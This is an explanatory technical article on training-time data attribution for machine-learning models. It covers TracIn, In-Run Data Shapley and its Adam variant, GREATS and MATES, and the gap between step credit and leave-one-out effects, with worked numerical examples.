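# Judging training-time data attribution by downstream performance

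## Training data attribution and two ways to test it

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. The behaviour might be the model's error rate on a set of medical questions, its answer to one prompt, or a tendency to produce toxic text. Researchers use the estimates to find mislabelled data, choose better training data, trace a false statement to its source, and work out how much a copyright holder's material contributed to a model. Some methods produce the estimates while the model is still training. Their developers mostly offer evidence that the estimates are useful. They remove or choose data according to the estimates, train a model on the resulting data, and report that it does better. Testing whether the estimates are correct requires a different kind of experiment.

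### How a model trains

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in small steps against the gradient.

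Data sets are too large to process all at once, so each step uses a small group of examples, called a batch. An optimizer is the rule that turns the batch's gradients into a change in the parameters. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose step $t$ is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters before the step, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move. (In practice the step uses the average gradient, which amounts to a smaller learning rate.) Because the formula is a sum, removing an example from the batch deletes only that example's term, which is very convenient for attribution. The after-effects are harder to account for, because every later step starts from slightly different parameters and uses slightly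 different gradients.

Adam, a more elaborate optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. For each parameter, it divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the step size depends on that parameter's own history. Most large models today are trained with a variant called AdamW, which *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the modern de facto optimizer. Under AdamW, an example no longer contributes a separate term, because its gradient also enters the divisor and remains in the running averages for many steps. Many attribution formulas nevertheless assume SGD.

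### What an attribution score claims

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, break the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which unit of training data to credit, and how to measure the unit's influence on the behaviour. The behaviour is usually the target loss, which is the loss on a set of examples held out of training. The unit is usually a single example, though it can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a whole data source. The method gives each unit a number, its attribution score. A larger absolute value means a stronger influence, and the sign shows whether the unit reinforced the behaviour (positive) or worked against it (negative). When the behaviour is a loss, a helpful example gets a negative score because it lowers the loss, so authors often flip the sign to make positive mean helpful.

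The most direct way to interpret an attribution score is as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, which is how much a model's behaviour changes when one example is removed from the training data and the model is trained again. Someone could test such an estimate by running that experiment. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation of a software library, distinguishes methods that estimate the effect of removing data and retraining from methods that instead track how much each example contributed to the fall in loss during training.

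Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point more formally in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They argue that an influence has a definite value only once someone has specified the behaviour, the change to the data (such as removing an example or giving it more weight), and the training process that carries the change through to the model. They tested this on an image classifier simple enough for them to compute the effects accurately, and found that changing any one of the three choices could reorder the examples even without approximation error. Two methods can therefore give different results for the same example and both be correct, because they are estimating different influences.

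The leave-one-out effect can also understate the influence of redundant examples. Suppose a training set contains two near-identical examples, and either one alone raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, while having both adds nothing further. Removing just one leaves accuracy unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, although together they account for the entire gain.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, deals with this by asking what an example adds to every possible subset of the others. Write $D$ for a training set of $n$ examples and $U(S)$ for the performance of a model trained on a subset $S$. The Shapley value of example $i$ is

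$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \left( U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right).$$

The last bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to one subset. The inner sum and the inverse binomial coefficient average it over all subsets of the same size, and the outer sum averages over sizes. In the twins example, each twin adds 30 points to the empty set and nothing to a set that contains the other, so each gets (30 + 0) / 2 = 15. The two values add up to the full gain of 30 points.

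The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. An example that never changes performance gets zero. Examples that contribute equally get equal values. When the performance measure is a sum of several measures, an example's value is the sum of its values under each. The values of all the examples add up to the total performance. These conditions are good reasons to use the Shapley value to divide a payment, but it is less clear whether they matter for choosing data. Deng and colleagues' survey reports an argument that the last condition is unnecessary in machine learning, since often only the ranking of the examples is needed.

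### Three times at which to compute scores

The most direct approach is to train many models. Measuring leave-one-out effects takes one new training run per example. Exact Shapley values require a model for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of a data set with n examples, and even sampling shortcuts require a number of training runs that grows at least linearly with n. A related approach, datamodels, trains models on many random subsets and fits a simple formula that predicts a model's output from its list of training examples. None of these methods is practical for a large language model.

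Shapley values from repeated retraining have problems besides the amount of computation they require. Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data give two different models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out that these values describe an example's average contribution to the models the training procedure tends to produce, not its contribution to the specific model a company has trained and released. The randomness also makes the values unstable.

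Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, take less computation because they work from the finished model and require no retraining. They use the gradients and the curvature of the loss at the end of training to estimate how the best-fitting parameters would shift if one example counted for slightly less. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but large networks generally satisfy neither assumption. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the dominant methods of this kind must also go through the whole training set once or twice more to collect every example's gradient. This often takes more computation than fine-tuning the model did, where fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a specific task.

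Training-time attribution, which several papers call "in-run", collects what it needs during training, when the gradients are already being computed. In-Run Data Shapley, introduced by Wang, Mittal and colleagues, values each example's contribution at every training step and adds up the results. With enough GPU memory, its fastest version runs at the speed of ordinary training. The scores apply to one specific model, trained on particular batches in a particular order. They can also show when an example mattered, which a method that uses only the final parameters cannot do. In a case study with GPT-2, a small language model, general text contributed a lot early in training whatever the target was, while text close to the target's subject mattered more later.

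In-Run Data Shapley is appealing for large models because it needs only one training run, adds little computation, and produces scores for the specific model being trained. However, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that it needs its held-out examples before training starts, so it can't be used to explain a sentence the model produces afterward. The original method was also built for SGD, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) had to rework it for Adam.

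Some methods span more than one of the three times. Some save a few copies of the model during training and do the scoring afterwards. *Traceprop* stores compressed gradients during the run for later use.

### Checking a prediction and improving a model

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 labelled emails, and an attribution method gives email 417 a score that predicts the target loss would fall by 0.02 if that email were removed. In a direct check, the engineers remove email 417, train again, and see whether the loss falls by about 0.02. Repeating this for many emails measures the scores' fidelity, which is how closely they match the measured effects. In a downstream test, the engineers discard the thousand emails with the worst scores, train a new filter, and see whether it catches more spam than the old one. Both tests require retraining on changed data, but only the direct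 check compares the predicted changes in loss with the measured ones.

The survey by Deng and colleagues groups evaluations of attribution similarly. Its main categories are counterfactual prediction (whether scores predict what happens when the data change), usefulness in downstream tasks, and the amount of computation required. A small remaining category covers measures that suit only particular methods.

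Counterfactual prediction has the strongest theoretical basis but many practical problems. Measuring leave-one-out effects for a whole data set takes one training run per example. The results may still be mostly noise, because with a large data set the models trained with and without one example are often indistinguishable, even after averaging over several random starts. The linear datamodeling score, which compares summed scores with the outputs of models trained on random subsets, typically needs only tens to hundreds of models. It assumes that the effects of single examples add up, and it compares only rankings, so it cannot detect scores of the wrong size. Direct checks are still worthwhile because estimates that take little compute have often aligned poorly with the true outcome of retraining neural networks, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes.

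Downstream tests measure performance on tasks that practitioners care about. In the survey, these include selecting training data, tracing facts to their source documents, and finding maliciously planted examples. But testing data selection requires a held-out set that represents the goal well, which can be hard to build. With large language models, few researchers can afford to repeat the full training on the selected data, so most use a shorter round of further training, and gains there may not carry over. Tests of fact tracing need training data in which the true source of each fact is known, and very few such datasets exist.

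One common experiment can count as either kind of test. Researchers remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and expect the model to get worse, or they remove the lowest-scoring ones and expect it to improve. The survey classifies this as counterfactual prediction, but it describes data selection in almost the same words. The experiment tests prediction when researchers check whether the output changed as the scores implied, although the test is coarse because they usually check only the direction of the change. It is a downstream test when they report the accuracy of the improved model.

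Running time, memory and storage don't affect whether attribution scores are right, but they strongly influence which tests people run. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that measures not tied to any application typically require hundreds or even thousands of retrained models. Tests tied to an application usually need less computation, but they give only a partial picture of attribution quality. The imbalance is especially strong for training-time methods, because their main appeal is that they avoid repeated retraining, which a direct check requires.

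Researchers disagree about which evidence should count. The survey recommends that future work report the linear datamodeling score alongside data selection experiments and costs, but its closing agenda asks the field to shift its focus towards downstream applications, arguing that correlations with retraining can mislead. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, go further and argue that attribution should be judged by its use in deciding what a model trains on. They concede that when a change to the data helps, the reason for making it may still have been wrong. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that researchers usually justify new methods by their agreement with targets such as leave-one-out retraining, but it evaluates its own improvements on fact tracing.

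In their 2026 study of attribution errors, Deng and colleagues say that the reliability of decisions about data "hinges directly on the accuracy of the attribution scores". They reason from accurate scores to good decisions. Much of the published evidence for training-time attribution would require the reverse inference, from a good decision to accurate scores. When a model trained on the selected data does better, what can we conclude about the scores?

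## How examples are scored while a model trains

Each training step changes the parameters slightly, which changes the target loss. A training-time method divides the change in loss among the examples in the batch and adds up each example's shares over the run. The formulas are short, and most of the difficulty lies in getting the gradients they need without slowing training.

### TracIn: following the target loss

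Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. TracIn's formula is the starting point for both In-Run Data Shapley and GREATS, a later method for selecting data. They began with an idealized case in which each training step uses a single example, and credited the fall in target loss during each step to the example used. An example's influence is the sum of these falls over every step that used it. If the target loss drops from 4.0 to 2.5 during training, the influences of all the examples add up to exactly 1.5, because each step starts from the loss where the previous one ended.

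Earlier methods defined influence in terms of a hypothetical change to the training set. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn instead keeps the training set fixed and tracks the model as it trains. The survey also calls the idealized version of TracIn unrealistic, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. For batches of several examples, Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the examples.

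They got around this with an approximation. When a step is small, the change in the target loss is roughly the target's gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters, entry by entry, and added up. This operation is the dot product. Under SGD the change in the parameters is itself a sum of the examples' gradients, so the approximate change in loss splits into one term per example. Writing $z$ for the training example, $z'$ for the target example and $b$ for the batch size, the score is

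$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and trains on one example per step with a learning rate of 0.01, and the target's gradient is (3, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 6 with the target's gradient, so a step on that example lowers the target loss by about 0.06. An example with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −2, so a step on it raises the target loss by about 0.02. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

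Applying the formula exactly means computing separate gradients for the examples at every step, which amounts to replaying the whole training run. Pruthi and colleagues proposed a shortcut, TracInCP, that uses only checkpoints, the copies of the parameters routinely saved during training. At each checkpoint, it computes the dot product for every training example and multiplies it by the learning rate. It then adds up each example's results across the checkpoints. This treats each example as if the model had trained on it once at every checkpoint, so TracInCP can also score examples that were never in the training set.

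The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. When Pruthi and colleagues used TracInCP to look for mislabelled pictures, they got more deer and frogs from the 30th checkpoint and more trucks from the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Late checkpoints carried less information, since the loss had flattened and the gradients were small. They also used only the parameters of the network's last layer, to save computation. Wang and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on which checkpoints one picks and that a single layer can give a biased picture of an example's contribution.

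### In-Run Data Shapley: dividing up one update

The examples in a batch change the target loss jointly, so Wang and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide each update's effect among them. Let $S$ be any subset of the batch at step $t$, and define its utility as the fall in the target loss if the update had used only $S$:

$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(w_t, z') - \ell\Big(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(w_t, z),\; z'\Big).$$

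Wang and colleagues subtract the two losses in the opposite order. Their utility is the change in the loss, so a helpful example gets a negative value, and their formula for the value begins with a minus sign. Yet they also describe the values as adding up to the loss reduction over the run, and in their experiments they discard examples with negative values as harmful. Both are correct only with the sign reversed, as it is above, so that a positive value means the example helped.

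Even for a single update, an exact Shapley value takes a lot of work. A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, and each would need a trial update and a new measurement of the target loss. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope there and, for more accuracy, its curvature. Using the slope alone gives

$$U^{(t)}(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

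An example now adds the same amount to every subset, whatever else is in it. The Shapley value is an average of these additions, so it equals that same amount:

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

This is TracIn's term for one step, with the batch size absorbed into the learning rate. (Wang and colleagues call it "TracIN-Ideal", although Pruthi and colleagues used that name for the exact differences in loss.) At this level of approximation, the Shapley value is the same number as the predicted change from leaving the example out of the full batch.

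The two calculations separate once the expansion includes curvature. The Hessian, written $H_t$ here, is the table of second derivatives of the target loss, and it describes how the loss's slope changes as the parameters move. With it, the value becomes

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z)^\top H_t \sum_{z_j \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z_j).$$

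The second term compares the example's gradient with the summed gradient of the whole batch, weighted by the curvature. If other examples push the parameters in the same direction and the loss curves upwards that way, each further push reduces the loss by less, so the term lowers the example's value. Suppose an example's first term is 0.10 and its curvature term is 0.02 when it is the only example of its kind in the batch, so its value is 0.08. Adding an identical copy to the batch doubles the curvature term for each, which lowers each value to 0.06. Their combined value is 0.12, less than twice the value of one copy alone. The first-order formula would give each copy 0.10 in either case.

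This correction sums only over the current batch, so it divides value among similar examples in that batch, not across the training set as Wang and colleagues say. With 16 documents in a batch and hundreds of thousands in the training set, two copies of a document will rarely be in the same batch, and when they aren't, this term doesn't reduce the value of either. The later copy may still score lower, because the model has already learned from the first and its gradient on the second is smaller. In that case, which copy gets more credit depends on the order of the data.

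Wang and colleagues score an example over the whole run by adding up its values from all the steps, with zero for any step whose batch did not include it. They can do this because the Shapley value is additive, which also lets them score an example against a set of target examples by adding its values for each target. Each step's value starts from the parameters that the actual run had reached, so the total leaves out any effect that the example's absence would have had on later steps.

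### Getting all the dot products from one backward pass

The formulas require each example's gradient separately, but ordinary training produces only the sum of the gradients over a batch. Training software computes gradients by backpropagation, a pass that works backwards through the network from the loss to the first layer, and it processes the whole batch together for speed. The obvious way to get separate gradients is to run backpropagation once per example, which means 16 passes instead of one for a batch of 16.

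Wang and colleagues found a way to compute the dot products without ever constructing the separate gradients. They call it the ghost dot-product, after "ghost clipping", a technique from privacy research that measures the size of each example's gradient in a similar way. It depends on a property of linear layers, which make up most of a language model. Such a layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers $a$, by a table of weights. During the backward pass, the software computes another list, $b$, which holds the rate at which the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $k$ is simply $a_j b_k$. The dot product of two such gradients therefore factors:

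$$\sum_{j,k} \big(a_j b_k\big)\big(a'_j b'_k\big) = (a \cdot a')\,(b \cdot b').$$

We can check this with a layer that has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the training example has $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, -1)$, and the target has $a' = (2, 1)$ and $b' = (1, 1)$. Written out in full, the training example's gradient has entries 3, −1, 6 and −2, and the target's has entries 2, 2, 1 and 1, so their dot product is 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The shorter method multiplies $a \cdot a' = 4$ by $b \cdot b' = 2$, which also gives 8. The difference in work is negligible here, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the shorter method needs only about 2,000 multiplications.

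Wang and colleagues get both lists for the target too by adding it to the training batch and running a single backward pass on the combined loss. One example's loss does not depend on another's outputs, so each $b$ is the same as if its example had been run alone. They multiply the two dot products within each layer and add the results across layers, which gives the dot product over all the weights in those layers. The target must not influence the update, so they then rebuild the training gradient from the stored lists without the target, which doesn't require a second pass.

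Text complicates the calculation because a layer processes many positions at once. For a passage of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the two dot products become two $T \times T$ tables. Forming these tables saves memory only if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. At 1,024 tokens, the length Wang and colleagues used, the layer must have more than about 2.1 million weights. For smaller layers, constructing the gradients takes less memory.

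The second-order term needs one extra backward pass. The Hessian multiplies the batch's summed gradient, which is the same for every example, so the software can compute that product once and compare each example with it.

Wang and colleagues timed these methods while training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a single A100 GPU:

| Version | Examples per second | Share of ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|
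| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 100% |
| First order, ghost method | 70.5 | 93% |
| Second order, ghost method | 34.4 | 45% |
| First order, separate gradients | 4.2 | 6% |
| Second order, separate gradients | 1.8 | 2% |

First-order scoring slowed training by about 7%, while second-order scoring slowed it to a little under half its ordinary speed. Wang and colleagues write that the ghost versions are more than 30 times faster than the direct ones, but their measurements give factors of about 17 and 19. The target examples also take up GPU memory. If they don't fit alongside the training batch, the software has to split the batch and make more passes, which takes longer.

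### Why Adam needs a different formula

Wang and colleagues derived their formulas for SGD but trained GPT-2 with AdamW, so their scores describe updates that the optimizer did not make. They acknowledge this and call SGD a practical stand-in. In the published version, they add that a formula for Adam is feasible, but hard to compute without building each example's gradient.

With $m$ for Adam's running average of gradients and $v$ for that of their squares, the update to each parameter is

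$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step of a run shows most clearly why this update does not split into one term per example. There is no history yet, and after Adam's standard correction for that, the fraction is the gradient divided by its own size. Suppose two examples contribute 3 and 1 to the gradient of some parameter. Adam moves the parameter by the learning rate. Remove the example that contributed 3 and it moves the parameter by the same distance. Each example taken alone would have produced the entire step, and removing either one changes nothing.

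Scoring is also harder later in training because part of each update comes from the momentum $m_{t-1}$. Earlier batches built up that momentum, so no example in the current batch is responsible for it.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding and colleagues deal with these problems in two stages. First they hold the optimizer's history fixed at the values it had in the actual run and ask what the example's gradient does to the current update. Then they simplify the divisor. They expand $1/(\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon)$ around its value at the previous step, which gives a constant plus a correction containing the square of the example's gradient. When they multiply this by the top of the fraction they get four terms, and they drop the two in which the example's gradient appears squared or cubed. With the sign again chosen so that positive means helpful, the remaining score is

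$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \frac{C_1 m_{t-1} + C_2 \nabla \ell(w_t, z)}{A_t}.$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on Adam's averaging rates and the step number, and $A_t$ is the divisor from the previous step. Dropping the two terms removes the expansion's correction entirely, so the method in effect assumes that one example does not change the divisor. This assumption is reasonable once $v$ has accumulated a long history, but much less so in the first few steps, where Ding and colleagues found that the approximation matched the formula with both terms less closely.

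The fixed divisor makes the fast computation possible again. It is the same for every example, so the software can apply it once to the target's gradient and then combine the result with each example's lists $a$ and $b$, without storing the examples' gradients. On GPT-2 Small, Ding and colleagues measured 87.85 samples per second with this method, against 92.41 for ordinary AdamW training. Peak memory was 5,179.6 megabytes, against 5,179.0 for AdamW. Computing a separate Adam update for each example ran at 25.58 samples per second and used 12,965 megabytes.

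The momentum term in the formula is odd for a Shapley value. Momentum would move the parameters whether or not the example was present, so it should cancel in a marginal contribution. Ding and colleagues keep it and give the same amount to every example in the batch. This cannot affect the ranking within a batch, but in comparisons across steps, the totals include an amount that depends on when training used each example.

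### Scoring candidates for the next update

The same quantities can also guide the choice of examples during training. In online selection, the software draws more examples than it needs at each step, scores them, and updates the model on the best ones. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), largely by the group behind In-Run Data Shapley, presents such a method. It again defines utility as the fall in the target loss from one update.

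GREATS does not simply take the candidates with the highest scores, because two near-duplicates could both score well although the second adds little. It chooses them one at a time:

1. Give each candidate $z$ its first-order score, $\eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$.
2. Select the candidate with the highest score. Call it $z^*$.
3. Subtract $\eta_t^2\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z)^\top H_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z^*)$ from the score of every candidate that remains.
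4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough candidates have been selected, then update the model on them.

Suppose three candidates start with scores of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07, and the second is nearly a copy of the first. After GREATS selects the first, the subtraction might reduce the second's score to 0.04 and leave the third's at 0.07, so GREATS selects the third next. GREATS adjusts scores only for the candidates already chosen, whereas a Shapley value would average over every possible set of other candidates. A candidate's final score in GREATS therefore depends on the order of selection.

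In the fast version, Wang and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as 1 in every direction and ignores interactions between parameters. Every quantity is then a dot product, which the ghost method can compute in the same backward pass. But the replacement makes the subtraction very small. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 0.00002, so the dot product between two candidates would have to be 50,000 times a candidate's dot product with the target for the subtraction to cancel that candidate's score. If the formula were applied as written, the subtraction would mostly reorder candidates with nearly equal scores, and the selection would be close to a ranking by TracIn's one-step score.

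In its experiments, GREATS selected half of each batch using between 5 and 16 target examples. It processed 71.3 examples per second on GPT-2 Small, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) reports a similar figure, 92% of ordinary throughput, from a separate comparison. Like the original In-Run Data Shapley, GREATS computes scores that assume SGD, so they don't match training with other optimizers. *OPUS* (2026), which presents a later selection method for pretraining and uses GREATS as a baseline, criticizes gradient-only scores for this reason. Its method estimates each example's one-step contribution from the update the optimizer would actually make.

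*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) scores examples more directly. It trains the current model for one step on a single example and uses the resulting fall in the target loss as that example's score. This requires no Taylor expansion, and the step can use whatever optimizer the run uses. However, each measurement took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a corpus of millions of documents.

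Yu and colleagues probe the main model on a sample of documents, then train BERT-base, a much smaller and older language model, to predict the scores of the rest from their text. BERT scores the entire corpus, and they draw 20% of the documents at random, favouring those with higher predicted scores. The randomness keeps some variety in the selection. After every 10,000 training steps, they probe the main model again, update BERT, and make a new selection. The first 10,000 steps use random data because there is nothing to probe yet.

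The updates are necessary because the scores change quickly. Yu and colleagues ranked 80,000 documents at several points in one run, and a Wikipedia passage about an American football game fell from near the very top after 20,000 steps to 22,998th after 30,000. A predictor trained once on an early or a late checkpoint never reached a rank correlation of 0.5 with fresh probes, while the regularly updated one reached about 0.7 by step 40,000.

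In MATES, probing, training BERT and scoring the corpus took 21.7% of all computation for a model with 410 million parameters and 11.5% for one with 1 billion. Most of that went into running BERT over the corpus, which takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the main model. MATES does not correct for duplicates. Each probe tests one example alone, and Yu and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the effects of the selected examples add up.

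### The target has to be chosen first

All these methods except TracInCP need the target examples during training. In-Run Data Shapley and GREATS include them in the backward pass, and MATES measures the loss on them in every probe. Pruthi and colleagues considered this requirement impractical for the step-by-step form of TracIn, so they used checkpoints instead. Wang and colleagues also suggest checkpoints as a fallback for targets that arrive after training, but they concede that it is unclear which checkpoints to use.

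The requirement matters little to a team training for a known benchmark, but it rules out explaining an output that nobody anticipated. The choice of target also determines which examples look helpful. MATES normally uses LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages. When Yu and colleagues tried other targets, including school science questions and a collection of instructions, the share of documents with positive scores was more than 20 percentage points lower.

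*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* proposes scoring each example by comparing its gradient with those of the other examples in its batch, which removes the need to choose a separate target in advance. But this score measures how well an example agrees with the rest of the training data, and doesn't estimate its contribution to any particular behaviour.

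## What a training-time score measures and what removing an example measures

In-Run Data Shapley and TracIn give each example a total credit that doesn't account for how removing the example would have changed later updates. The total can therefore differ from how much the loss would rise without the example. Even a model with one parameter can show how large the difference can be.

### A run with two updates

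Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and the target loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is zero at $w = 1$. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and makes one update on example A, then one on example B. Both examples have the same loss function as the target, so they differ only in when the model trains on them.

The gradient is $w - 1$. The update on A moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5, and the update on B moves it from 0.5 to 0.75. The target loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.03125. Each batch holds one example, so A gets credit for the whole first drop, 0.375, and B for the whole second drop, 0.09375. The second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley gives exactly these values because this loss has no terms above second order.

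If we drop A and replay the run, the parameter is still 0 when training reaches B, and the update on B moves it to 0.5. The final loss is 0.125 instead of 0.03125, a rise of 0.09375. If we drop B instead, the run ends after A's update, also at 0.5, so the loss rises by the same amount even though A has four times B's credit.

Two half-price coupons work the same way. When they are applied one after the other to a price of 100, the first saves 50 and the second saves 25, but removing either coupon raises the final price by 25.

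The credits differ from the removal effects because B makes up for most of A's absence. Without A, B's update starts from 0, where its gradient is twice as large as in the original run, and it lowers the loss by 0.375 instead of 0.09375. That recovers 0.28125 of the 0.375 credited to A, so removing A raises the final loss by 0.09375.

The same thing happens with the utility that underlies In-Run Data Shapley. Wang and colleagues define the utility of a subset of the training data as the sum of its utilities at each step, and they interpret this sum as the total change in loss if the run had used only that subset. But every term in the sum starts from the parameters that the full run had reached. For the subset containing only B, the sum is 0.09375, because it measures B's update from 0.5, where A had left the parameter. A run that used only B would start from 0 and lower the loss by 0.375.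 The sum is correct for the full training set, and for A alone because nothing came before it, but in general it does not measure the performance of a model trained on the subset.

If we compute Shapley values from the real runs instead, the values for A and B are equal. Each example adds 0.375 to the fall when it is alone and 0.09375 when the other is present, so each gets the average, 0.234375. The two values add up to the full fall of 0.46875. The step credits from In-Run Data Shapley add up to the same total, but most of it goes to whichever example came first.

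Step credit can also be too low. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0, and the target loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$. With a learning rate of 1, example C moves $u$ to 1. The target loss stays at 0.5 because $uv$ is still 0, so C gets no credit. Example D, which has the same loss as the target, then moves $v$ to 1, which lowers the target loss to 0, so D gets 0.5 of credit. If we remove C, both parameters are still 0 when training reaches D, so the gradient is zero and D changes nothing. Removing C therefore raises the final target loss from 0 to 0.5, even though C got no credit.

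None of these differences comes from a poor approximation. On GPT-2, Wang and colleagues measured relative errors below 10% for the first-order estimate of one update's effect and below 4% for the second-order estimate. These results are evidence that the scores record what each update did in the actual run, but not that they predict what would have happened without the example.

### Dropping an example and replaying the run

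The quantity we computed by dropping A is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. To measure it for an example $z$ that the model trained on at step $s$, we take these steps:

1. Start from the parameters $w_s$ that the original run had reached, and make the update at step $s$ without $z$.
2. Make all the later updates with the original batches, order and learning rates, recomputing the gradients at the new parameters.
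3. Subtract the original run's final target loss from the new one.

With $w'_T$ for the final parameters of the replayed run and $w_T$ for those of the original, the effect is

$$\Delta^{(s)}(z, z') = \ell(w'_T, z') - \ell(w_T, z').$$

A positive value means the example helped. The replay keeps the starting parameters and everything else fixed, so it measures the effect on one particular model, which ordinary leave-one-out retraining does not. The replay can also give two copies of a document different values if they appear at different steps. An influence function can't, because it uses only the finished model, where the two copies have identical gradients.

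The idea goes back to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They wanted to find training examples that harm neural networks, which engineers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. They imagined a training run that omits an example every time it would appear but still divides each batch's gradient by the original batch size, so the remaining examples do not gain weight. If training passes through the data only once, omitting the example everywhere is the same as omitting it from one update.

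With several passes, the summed effects of omitting a document from each pass separately can be very different from the effect of omitting it from all of them. Suppose A and B are the same document, seen once in each of two passes. Omitting it from either pass raises the final loss by 0.09375, for a sum of 0.1875. Omitting it from both leaves the parameter at 0 and raises the loss by 0.46875, because neither copy is there to make up for the other. The document's total step credit equals this effect of 0.46875 because the document is the entire training set and step credits always add up to the total fall in loss.

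### SGD-influence

Measuring these effects means replaying training once for each example. Hara and colleagues considered that demanding even for about 100 examples, so they derived an estimate that follows the missing example's effect through the rest of training.

Under SGD, leaving $z$ out of step $s$ shifts the parameters by $\eta_s \nabla \ell(w_s, z)$, which is exactly the movement that $z$ would have cancelled. From then on, both runs use the same batches, but they compute gradients at slightly different parameters. The gradients differ by roughly the shift multiplied by the curvature of the batch's loss. Each later update therefore multiplies the shift by $I - \eta_t K_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $K_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $t$. (The Hessian in In-Run Data Shapley is that of the target loss.) At the end of training, multiplying the shift by the target's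 gradient turns it into a change in the target loss:

$$\Delta^{(s)}(z, z') \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(w_T, z')^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \left(I - \eta_t K_t\right)\right] \nabla \ell(w_s, z).$$

Hara and colleagues used the name SGD-influence for the true shift in the parameters. Later papers, including one by Deng and colleagues, use the name for the estimate of that shift.

TracIn's one-step score has a similar form, but it uses the target's gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end of training and omits the product of later updates. The two scores are nearly equal when few steps remain and the learning rate is small, because the product is then close to the identity matrix and the target's gradient changes little before training ends.

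In the one-parameter example, the second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so each later update multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Leaving out A shifts the parameter by −0.5, and B's update halves that to −0.25. Leaving out B shifts it by −0.25, and no later update changes that. The target's gradient at the end is also −0.25, so multiplying it by the shift gives an estimate of 0.0625 for both examples.

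| Quantity | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order step score | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Step credit | 0.375 | 0.09375 | 0.46875 |
| Shapley value from real runs | 0.234375 | 0.234375 | 0.46875 |
| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect | 0.09375 | 0.09375 | 0.1875 |
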